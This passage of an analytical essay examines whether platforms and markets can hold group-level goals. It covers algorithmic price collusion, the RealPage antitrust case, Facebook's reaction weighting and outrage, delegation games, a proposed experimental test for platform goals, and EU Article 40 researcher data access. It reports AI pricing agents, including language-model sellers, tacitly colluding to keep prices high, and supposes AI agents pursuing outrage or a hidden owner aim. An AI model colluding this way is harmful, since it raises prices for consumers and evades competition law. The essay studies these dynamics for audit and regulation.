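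Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem when they ran 100 simulations of two Q-learning sellers, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, competing for a million rounds. The sellers usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable equilibrium. At the first seller's true cost, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the researchers' example limit of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was about 0.003. A regulator who thought 0.3 plausible would therefore have passed a seller whose price was too high, even though nobody had lied to the software about costs. The researchers conclude that regulators must investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and suggest that vendors of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter.

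Testing one firm's data also cannot by itself establish a pattern between firms, because the firm's regret can be the same whether its rivals helped bring about the high prices or just happened to charge them. The auditor therefore needs records from every seller. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* describes a market in which a seller with vanishing calibrated regret ends up charging high prices because its rival leads it to do so. In that market, only the rival's records would fail the audit.

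### What the law requires

Competition law in the United States and the European Union uses neither criterion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and American courts have come to require an agreement, or "meeting of minds". In practice they nearly always want evidence of communication. Harrington explains that high prices are legal, as is a scheme of rewards and punishments that firms reach without communicating. Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty covers agreements, decisions by associations of firms and "concerted practices", and EU courts have looked for a "joint intention" or "concurrence of wills". Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, identifies a gap in Article 101 where self-learning algorithms coordinate prices without human input or an explicit agreement.

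The best-known American case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that competing landlords agreed to share private data through the software, including new leases and expected occupancy, and to use it to align their rents. It also alleges that rules in the software, called guardrails, tended to push rents above the competitive level. According to the statement, RealPage and the landlords knew that this was the software's purpose and spoke of a rising tide that lifts all ships.

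If the allegations are true, participants aimed for high rents, and each landlord had signed a contract with RealPage. A law about agreements therefore fits this case far better than a case where two algorithms separately learn to keep prices high.

RealPage and the federal government proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Limits on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and landlords must be free to reject recommendations. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that the company pays no penalty and admits no wrongdoing. These terms change the software's inputs and rules,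 so they could also reduce high rents that nobody intended.

In spring 2026, the government defended its RealPage settlement in court against critics (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). In July, the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, still referred to the court's entry of the RealPage judgment as a future event. Several states reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In a separate class action, a federal court approved settlements that give renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

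Some states and cities have written new rules. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids them to use or distribute such a method as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce anyone into adopting its recommended prices. Plaintiffs can also sue more easily because they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. But they must still show a conspiracy or coercion, so two sellers whose algorithms separately learned to charge high prices would probably not break this law. San Francisco went further in 2024 and banned automated rent-setting. Hartline and colleagues criticise the ban for also excluding software that promotes competition.

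### Agreement without anyone who agreed

Harrington imagines two managers who each buy learning software, unaware that the other has done the same. Prices rise and both managers are pleased, but neither agreed to anything or foresaw the result. To find collusion, an American court would have to find a meeting of minds in the software, and Harrington doubts that it would. John Searle argued in 1980 that a program can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. Even a program that understood its own prices would also need to understand that its rival was relying on it for a meeting of minds to exist.

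Today's language models make that argument less convincing, since some of Fish and colleagues' sellers wrote plans to avoid price wars. But the legal result would probably be the same. A human manager may lawfully keep prices high in the hope that competitors will too, as long as they don't communicate about it, and a model's private notes describing the same strategy would hardly be more incriminating.

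A legal test based on agreement requires an aim that the participants share. No participant holds a group-level goal, so even a perfect investigation of their intentions would find nothing to prosecute. Harrington therefore proposes banning certain pricing algorithms directly, perhaps under the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against "unfair methods of competition". Hartline and colleagues' audit also does not require proof of intent.

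### From prices to platforms

An auditor of the invented video platform could use the benchmark of independent behaviour. If an AI agent sometimes posted calm videos at random, the auditor could tell from its records how many more views it would have gained by posting them more often. That shortfall is the agent's regret. If every agent's regret is close to zero, posting outrage gets each of them about as many views as it could, given what the others post, and the platform may be in an ordinary equilibrium. If agents kept posting outrage when calm videos would have brought more views, the pursuit of views would not explain it, though bad learning or a hidden aim still might.

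The benchmark works less well for users, because they present a worse version of the problem of unknown costs. Nobody knows what an hour of angry videos is worth to the person watching, and an auditor who is free to assume any value can make almost any habit look like a best response.

The auditor could also show copies of the agents fake view counts that make it look as though the company had capped outrage videos, and see whether they switch to angry titles. An agent that cares only about views might switch too, so the auditor would have to compare the response with what such an agent would do on its own. Similarly, an auditor can learn little from a seller's price cut without knowing the seller's most profitable response.

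Both methods require access that outsiders rarely have. The company would need to record how likely its algorithm was to show each video, because nobody can reliably reconstruct those probabilities later. The agents' owners would need to hand over working copies of the agents. RealPage agreed to let the government inspect its documents and interview its employees, but only to settle a lawsuit about alleged agreements. If nobody on a platform had agreed to anything, an auditor would need some other legal right to access.

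## How can one show that no participant holds the goal?

To show that nobody wanted an outcome, an investigator has to examine each participant's attitude towards it, because no single document can settle the question. One email can be enough to show that somebody did want it. In the RealPage case, the landlords' talk of a rising tide would show this if the allegations are true.

### Four states of a participant

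A participant in the invented video platform might want outrage for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as views. It might know that outrage is rising and tolerate it, or it might not know. To help tell these states apart, one can ask what the participant does when outrage falls, and whether it would accept less outrage if it could still have everything else it wants.

| State | When outrage falls | Offered the same gains with less outrage | Compatible with a group-level goal? |
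|---|---|---|---|
| Wants outrage | Tries to restore it | Refuses | No |
| Uses outrage as a means | Tries to restore it while it pays | Accepts | No |
| Knows and tolerates it | Does nothing to restore it | Accepts | Yes |
| Does not know | Does nothing to restore it | Has no reason to refuse | Yes |

If a participant wants outrage, even only as a means, this rules out a group-level goal, because the participant's own aim is enough to predict that outrage will return. For example, a ranking algorithm that maximises watch time will restore outrage as long as outrage is the best way to keep users watching. Ascribing a further goal to the whole platform would not improve that prediction.

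However, both claims must be about the same outcome. An AI agent that makes angry videos to collect views uses only the outrage in its own videos as a means. If its rivals' angry videos disappeared, it would have no reason to replace them. So it doesn't hold the goal of keeping outrage at 30 per cent of all viewing, just as a termite doesn't hold the goal of building a mound.

It is disputed whether a participant who tolerates an outcome holds it as a goal. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt and drills anyway, but would gladly switch to a painless drill. The dentist accepts the pain but does nothing in order to cause it. The same distinction applies to a company that knows about an outcome and leaves it alone, although it is much harder to be sure whether the company is aiming at the outcome or only tolerating it.

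### What Facebook's documents show

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts in its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions". In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) described the aim as getting people to connect more and consume less media in isolation. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

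Less publicly, the company also wanted the change to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on internal documents showing that all three had fallen through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Neither this motive nor the public one had anything to do with anger.

Under the internal points system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. Without the multipliers for how closely people were connected, a baby photo with 100 likes and 2 significant comments would score 100 + 2 × 30 = 160. A post that starts a quarrel and gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 15 significant comments would score 20 + 10 × 5 + 15 × 30 = 520.

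It would be too simple to say that nobody foresaw the result. Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces a staff member's question about whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. What began as a suspicion became established knowledge over the next two years:

| When | What staff learned | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Many users felt that their feeds had got worse, and BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that divisive posts were doing best | Cut the weight of reactions from five likes to four |
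| 2019 | Posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content | Dropped a plan to lower the weight of some reactions worldwide |
| Spring 2020 | Early tests showed that weakening a boost for posts likely to be reshared reduced false content | Weakened it for civic and health posts |
| September 2020 | Further research had found that users disliked receiving angry reactions | Cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero |

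The publishers and political parties that supplied much of the content used anger in their posts to reach people, but they did not want an angrier Facebook. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to raise the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". Many parties worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

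Judging from these documents, it seems plausible that no participant wanted the outcome, but not that the system was pursuing it. After Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity stayed the same. If the system had been steering towards such content, it should have found another route to it. It is unclear how long the improvement lasted, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that such content rebounded.

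Facebook's software could halve the ranking score of a post it classified as harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, but the engineers had not set a maximum score, and a few posts scored as much as a billion. Those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. An outsider could easily have mistaken this earlier failure for resistance and thought that something was defending the posts.

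Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the documents, and journalists chose what to report. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Washington Post for implying that Facebook promoted anger because division was good for business. The extra weight applied to all five new reactions, including "love", and Techdirt calls the consequences unintended. That is a fair reading of the original decision, but it is less convincing for the period after 2019, when the company knew that the reactions differed and still weighted them equally. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, quote a staff member's explanation that "the voice of caution" had won.

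### Is a goal that the company tolerates the company's goal?

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook weaken the reshare boost more widely. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. One could object that from then on the anger was Facebook's own goal, because the company knew of the outcome, had a remedy and chose to keep the outcome. On this view, a firm that does this must count as holding a goal, since otherwise any firm could avoid having goals by never writing them down.

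The objection is right about responsibility, since a company that knowingly leaves harm in place may deserve as much blame as one that sought it. But tolerance explains only why nobody stopped the pattern, not how the system produces it or what the system will do when something gets in the way. For example, knowing that Zuckerberg had declined a remedy would not help anyone predict what a Polish party would post if comments stopped counting toward a post's ranking. That prediction would require knowing what the party wanted and what the ranking rewarded.

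This reply would not hold if managers rejected every remedy that worked and approved only those that failed. Their vetoes would then help the outcome survive, and they would be using it as a means, whatever they called it. The best test is a remedy that sacrifices nothing else the company wants, because a company that merely tolerates the outcome has no reason to refuse it. Facebook found that removing the angry reaction's weight did not reduce activity, and the weight was still zero a year later. This suggests that the company had tolerated anger for the sake of interactions. The evidence is modest, because Facebook had rejected similar proposals before it knew that they would not reduce activity.

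### What the courts have added

Lawsuits can bring out documents that no company would publish, and plaintiffs have good reason to look for a motive. Thousands of US cases now allege that social media companies knowingly sought to addict children. In the first to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta (Facebook's parent company) and YouTube had been negligent, and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July.

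Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care and requires no aim, so the verdict against Meta is by itself compatible with a company that tolerated harm without wanting it. But Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury determined that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. On that description, the company aimed at heavy use and tolerated the harm that followed. An investigator therefore has to assess heavy use and harm separately, since "Meta's goal" could refer to either.

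Other cases have established less about motive than the sums involved might suggest. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) recounts a trial in Oakland, California, in which four states argued that Meta had deliberately designed features to addict children. Meta denied this and settled with nearly all the states for up to $18 billion in the trial's second week, before Zuckerberg could testify, so the jury never decided the question. In New Mexico, where the state argued that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health, a jury did find thousands of violations, with a penalty of $375 million. A judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm.

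At the end of October, Meta settled with two teenagers whose cases were about to be tried together in Los Angeles. That left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant.

If determined plaintiffs searched a company's files for years and found nobody who wanted an outcome, that would be fairly good evidence that nobody in the company wanted it. But it would be little evidence about the other participants, because plaintiffs look for motives in organisations that can pay damages, and seldom in users, small publishers or an algorithm.

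### Loyal agents and bad outcomes

Algorithms and AI agents may leave no memos, so an investigator has to infer their goals from their behaviour. The methods for single systems can be used for this, with the other participants' behaviour held fixed. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a participant tolerates an outcome or doesn't know about it, because in both cases it does nothing. The investigator doesn't need to tell which is true, since both are compatible with a group-level goal.

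When AI agents act for people, a bad result may mean either that an agent disobeyed its owner or that several obedient agents interfered with each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a way to tell which happened. In its model, each person hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then play a game with one another.

In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 if it is alone on the autobahn and 3 if both cars take it. It scores 2 if it is alone on the beachfront road and 0 if both take that one. Suppose each car has exactly the same goal as its passengers. Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3 each. If they had taken different roads, they would have averaged (6 + 2)/2 = 4.

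Sourbut and colleagues measure four things, and the best possible score on each is 1. The scores below are for the two cars stuck together on the autobahn.

| Measure | What it asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | Does the car want what its passenger wants? | 1 |
| Individual capability | How well does the car do for itself, given the other's choice? | 1 |
| Collective alignment | How close are the cars' preferences to what is best for both together? | 0.35 |
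| Collective capability | How much of the gap between the worst stable outcome and the best one do they close by working together? | 0 |

If the cars arranged to take different roads on half of all days, they would average 3.5 and their collective capability would be 0.5. If one passenger preferred the beachfront and the car took the autobahn anyway, individual alignment would fall. Correcting that car would fix this problem, but changing how closely either car follows its passenger's preferences would not clear the congestion.

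They also prove an upper limit on how far the people can fall short of their best joint result, given how well their agents score. Even perfect individual alignment and capabilities guarantee only that no one could do better without someone else doing worse, because the agents may give the people's interests different weights.

In tests on randomly generated games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes, estimates of alignment were far more accurate than estimates of capability, which is encouraging for an investigator. Capability is harder to estimate because it depends on what an agent could have achieved instead, and an agent of fixed ability may never reveal that. But the test data included everyone's payoffs, which are what an investigator of a real platform is trying to find out. The model also leaves out people who act for themselves, as users do when they share a clip.

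High individual alignment can show that an agent has no aim that its owner lacks, but it can't rule out that the owner holds the goal. If the owner of several thousand AI agents secretly wanted outrage, perfectly loyal agents would want it too and would get perfect alignment scores. The pattern of scores doesn't reveal a group-level goal either, since the congestion on the autobahn shows the same pattern and is an ordinary equilibrium.

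### Replacing participants one at a time

A more direct approach is to replace a participant and see whether the pattern survives. On the video platform, the company could put a different manager in charge of ranking, run the AI agents on another developer's model, or open the site to a new group of users. The investigator should know each replacement's aims, and these should differ from the aims of the participant under suspicion. The other participants also need time to respond, because their response would restore outrage if the goal belonged to the group.

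If outrage ends when one manager leaves, that manager may have been its source, although a manager can be necessary to an outcome without aiming for it. If outrage continues whichever participant is replaced, no single participant's aim was necessary for it, but someone may still have held that aim. Suppose two owners of AI agents both want outrage, and either alone could keep it at 30 per cent. When the investigator replaces one, the other keeps outrage at that level, so the test detects neither owner's aim. Outrage would fall only if the investigator replaced both at once.

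Testing every combination of replacements soon becomes impractical. With 20 participants, there are 20 single replacements, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It makes more sense to replace participants as a group if they would gain from the same outcome, such as all the agents whose owners sell something to angry people.

The replacement may also acquire the goal. A manager hired to reduce outrage but paid by the number of comments might, within a year, be defending outrage because it raises their bonus. The pattern would have survived, but a participant would hold the goal again. The investigator therefore has to check whether the replacement holds the goal at the end of the test as well as at the start, and to vary what the job rewards as well as who does it.

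Nobody appears to have replaced managers, models and user groups in turn on a live platform. When Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, it changed one rule but left the participants in place. The closest natural test is Twitter's change of owner. Its algorithm favoured right-wing content both before and after Elon Musk bought the company, but users, staff and the algorithm also changed, so the comparison cannot show why this pattern persisted.

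## What would a test of a live platform consist of?

A test for a group-level goal would combine methods that researchers have so far used separately. On the invented video platform, where outrage has climbed to 30 per cent of viewing, it could have eight steps:

1. Write down the candidate goal and its rivals before looking at the data. The candidate here is keeping outrage at about 30 per cent. The rivals are a side effect, an equilibrium, a means to views or watch time, and one participant's hidden aim.
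2. Fix the boundary. The ranking algorithm, its training, the AI agents and the users are inside. The company's engineers, who will make the changes, are outside.
3. Write down what each explanation predicts for the later steps, as numbers.
4. Disturb the outcome by lowering the ranking scores of outrage videos, and see whether the old level returns.
5. Block the usual route by also stopping the algorithm from retraining, and see whether outrage returns by another.
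6. Change what outrage leads to, for instance by supplying calm videos that hold users just as long, and see whether the system still seeks it.
7. Replace participants, singly and in groups that would gain from the same outcome.
8. Test the surviving explanation on data that played no part in choosing it.

The investigators also have to define in advance what counts as a return to the old level. They might require outrage to make up at least 28 per cent of users' time in the fourth week. They have to count titles, comments and shared clips as well as recommended videos, or they would miss the kind of workaround they are looking for. They should also record what owners tell their agents, because MacDermott and colleagues point out that the goal-directedness of a system that follows instructions shows fully only when the instructions are among the measured variables.

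The table gives invented predictions for the share of communities in which outrage returns within a month. In every column, the engineers first lower the scores of outrage videos.

| Explanation | Algorithm keeps retraining (step 4) | Algorithm stays fixed (step 5) | Calm videos hold users as long (step 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Equilibrium between users' tastes and ranking | 80% | 10% | 10% |
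| Means to views or watch time | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Hidden aim of one participant | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Group-level goal | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the algorithm stays fixed, agents that only want views could still use angrier titles to attract them, so step 6 is needed to show that outrage is a means of getting views. Only replacing participants can distinguish between the last two rows.

### Fifty communities

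The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the engineers lower the scores of outrage videos in 50 separate communities and let the algorithm keep retraining, and the old level returns within a month in 40 of them. As with the mouse that goes for the cheese four times in five, predicting each return with a probability of 0.8 scores better than predicting it with a probability of 0.5, by about 0.19 nats per community, or 9.6 nats for all 50. The result is therefore about 15,000 times (e^9.6) as probable at a return rate of 80 per cent as at 50 per cent.

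This is strong evidence against a side effect, under which a return was unlikely. But it doesn't favour a goal over an equilibrium, because a return had a probability of 80 per cent under both, so both gain the same 9.6 nats. The calculation uses only the rate of return, not what anyone is aiming for, so fifty balls in fifty bowls would get the same score if 40 of them rolled back to the bottom.

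The figure of 9.6 nats is also too high if the investigators chose 80 per cent after seeing the result. That rate fits 40 returns out of 50 better than any other, and a rate chosen to fit the result can never do worse than the coin. If the true rate were 50 per cent and 30 communities happened to recover, a fitted rate of 60 per cent would still appear to gain 1 nat. A fairer method, which reduces the gain to 7.7 nats, averages the probability of the result over every rate from 0 to 100 per cent with equal weight, much as Orseau and colleagues averaged over possible devices.

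Fitting one number therefore distorts the result only slightly here, but a flexible model has many numbers to fit. Each one improves the fit by roughly half a nat on average through luck, so a model with 20 of them could gain about 10 nats where there was nothing to find. MacDermott and colleagues call the average over recorded runs an unbiased estimate of their goal-directedness score. This is right for a policy fixed beforehand, but choosing the best-fitting policy on the same runs pushes the estimate up.

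### Blocking the usual route

In 50 more communities, the engineers lower the scores and also stop the algorithm from retraining, so that it can't learn to promote outrage videos again. Outrage returns in 25 of them, or 50 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the first group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 48 percentage points, so retraining probably caused some of the returns in the first group.

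The equilibrium predicted about 5 returns and the goal about 40. Relative to the coin, they score −25.5 and −11.2 nats respectively. Both predicted the result much worse than a coin would have, so neither explanation is right as it stands. An investigator who compared only these two could wrongly accept the goal, because it scores 14 nats higher, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one.

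Even if outrage returns only as often as a coin lands heads, the returns may not be accidental. If outrage hardly ever recovered by accident, 25 returns would show that something had restored it by another route. The investigators need a further group of untouched communities to judge this. An election, for example, might have raised outrage everywhere, and the disturbed communities could then have climbed back to their old level without making up for the disturbance.

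The investigators would next find out how outrage came back. Suppose it came back in 20 of the 25 communities through angrier titles, most of them written by agents with the same owner. That would suggest a hidden aim, or an owner who is unusually good at collecting views. Step 6 would distinguish these explanations by removing the advantage in views, and step 7 by replacing that owner's agents. If users had instead passed clips to one another, the investigators would have to ask whether those users simply wanted the clips.

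### Many candidate goals

Outrage is only one goal a platform might seem to have. An investigator could also test for fear, envy, short videos or visits after midnight, and report whichever scored best.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each with predictions fixed in advance, and the coin is the right model. The probability that any one candidate beats the coin by *x* nats or more is at most e^−*x*, which for 9.6 nats is about 1 in 15,000. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 does so can be up to 1,000 times as high, or about 1 in 15. Searching through 1,000 goals therefore reduces the 9.6 nats by ln 1,000 = 6.9, to 2.7. If the investigator also fitted each candidate to the data, the reduction would be larger.

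The simplest remedy is to search in some communities and test the best candidate in others. The explanation about one owner's angry titles would also need testing in other communities, since the investigators thought of it only after seeing the results.

The last step should cover later months, different communities, and a disturbance that the investigators haven't tried before, such as hiding view counts from the agents. The disturbance is needed because a spurious goal can still predict well in new communities that resemble the old ones.

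### Spillover, delay, ethics and cost

The calculation treats the 50 communities as independent, but users belong to several and agents post in hundreds. If agents learn to write angrier titles in one community, they may do the same in others. In the extreme case, the communities would form groups of five that share agents, and each group would always recover or fail together. The experiment would then have 10 independent results instead of 50, and the 9.6 nats would shrink to 1.9.

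Spillover can also hide a goal. If the 50 communities supply 1 per cent of an agent's views, the agent has little reason to change its habits for them. The engineers could instead disturb a whole language or country at once, since users and agents within one mostly deal with one another, but a platform has far fewer languages and countries than communities.

A month may be too short to test a system that adapts slowly. Engineers might retrain the algorithm every week while owners rewrite their agents' instructions twice a year, and users may take even longer to form new habits. A year-long test would capture these responses, but it would also expose the results to elections, new competitors and updates to the agents' models. Investigators can partly correct for such events by comparing the results with communities they left alone, provided that the experimental changes don't affect those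 communities too.

Lowering the scores of outrage videos is probably harmless to most users, and many have asked for it. Other parts of the test are harder to justify. A system that holds outrage at 30 per cent should also bring it down from 45, but the company could check this only by deliberately making people angrier. In step 5, the investigators have to watch outrage come back without intervening. They could limit the harm by only lowering outrage, excluding children's communities, and stopping if outrage rose above its original level. Asking everyone in a community for consent is fairer, but people who know about the experiment may behave differently.

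Fifty communities per group are enough to detect only large effects. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 50 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, investigators need about 36 communities per group, and for a drop from 80 to 70 per cent, about 290. One round with groups of 50 takes 350 communities: 50 for each of steps 4 to 6, 50 left alone and 50 for each of three replacements. Step 8 needs new ones. The company would also lose some advertising revenue wherever calmer feeds shortened people's visits.

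### Who could run it

| Step | Company | Regulator | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Goals, boundary, predictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Disturb outrage | In whole communities | Through the company | In volunteers' feeds, with a browser extension |
| 5. Block the usual route | Yes | Through the company | An extension can keep hiding videos but can't stop the algorithm from retraining |
| 6. Change what outrage leads to | Yes | Through the company | In a simulation |
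| 7. Replace participants | Its managers and algorithm, but agents only with their owners' help | Through the company | In a simulation |
| 8. Test on new data | Yes | Yes, with data from the company | Yes, if they can get data |

The company could do most of this alone, but it has a stake in the result. Outsiders could reduce that problem by writing the predictions and publishing them before the engineers begin.

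Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X showed that browser extensions need no permission from the platform, but a few volunteers are too small a share of the agents' audience to provoke a response. Simulations can go through all eight steps. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using simple models with collective agents to predict the effects of interventions when a detailed simulation would take a lot of computation or be impossible. A simulation's main use here would be to replace the invented percentages in the table of predictions with better ones, though it can't show what the real participants would do.

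### What Article 40 allows

The European Union has the most developed rules on outsiders' access to platform data. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 puts special duties on very large platforms and search engines, which roughly a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

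The text of Article 40, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces, creates three kinds of access:

- The Commission and the national regulator can require a company to hand over data needed to check compliance, and to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms.
- Researchers whom the regulator has vetted can get data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, show that they need it and publish their results free of charge.
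- Researchers who meet most of these conditions, including those at non-profit organisations, can get publicly accessible data directly from the company.

Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU and measures against them. Peers lists harm to elections, public debate, minors and mental well-being among these risks, which can come from a service's design or from how people use it. A study of rising outrage would probably qualify, and the researchers wouldn't have to show that anybody intended the increase.

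The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how vetted access works. It gives examples of data that researchers can request, including what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, records of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature on different users. Past A/B tests may be the closest outsiders can get to steps 4 and 5. Researchers could write down what each explanation predicts for a test before the company sends the results.

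The regulator in the country where the platform is established has 80 working days to decide on an application, and can extend the deadline if it gives reasons. The company then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. Under the Commission's regulation, commercial considerations may change how a company gives access but don't automatically justify a refusal.

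These are rights to data, and nothing in Article 40 lets a researcher or regulator order a company to disturb 50 communities. The Commission can order a company to change its practices after finding a breach. It can instead accept binding commitments from the company, which might offer to run an experiment as one of them. Article 40 also doesn't apply to the owners of AI agents, whose instructions to those agents may never pass through the platform.

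### How access has worked

Vetted access has started slowly. The Commission's regulation took effect on 29 October 2025, according to UKE's *Delegated Act on Data Access for Researchers Enters into Force* (2025). One team, including two members who had taken part in a pilot project on the procedure, had applied for TikTok data the day before, when the application website opened. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria, as the team recounts in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Among other things, the team had not sufficiently shown that it was independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure.

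By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The roundtable was meant to help launch the first requests to platforms, which suggests that no vetted researcher had yet received any data. Much of the work falls on Ireland's regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025 (Coimisiún na Meán, *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access*, 2025).

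Applicants also have to request specific data without knowing what a company holds, a problem Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues describe in *The Great Data Standoff*. The regulation requires companies to publish catalogues of their data. These needn't be complete, but researchers may request data that isn't listed. The problem is especially serious for researchers looking for a group-level goal, who need data on the whole platform and may not know in advance which route outrage will take. Klinger adds that access expires after a fixed period, so researchers who expect slow adaptation would have to justify a long period from the start.

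Access to public data has a longer record, with mixed results. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which surveyed researchers and interviewed 19 of them, found significant difficulties in getting data. A volunteer tracker shows that TikTok approved 11 of 13 applications, while X rejected 11 of 23 (Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*). These numbers are small and include only applications that researchers chose to report. TikTok says that it approved 130 applications in the EU in the second half of 2025 and that researchers can download up to 100,000 video and comment records a day.

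The Commission has begun to enforce this part of the Act. It preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had put barriers in researchers' way, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. It issued its first fine under the Act to X. On 16 July 2026 it accepted X's plan for transparency and researchers' access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).
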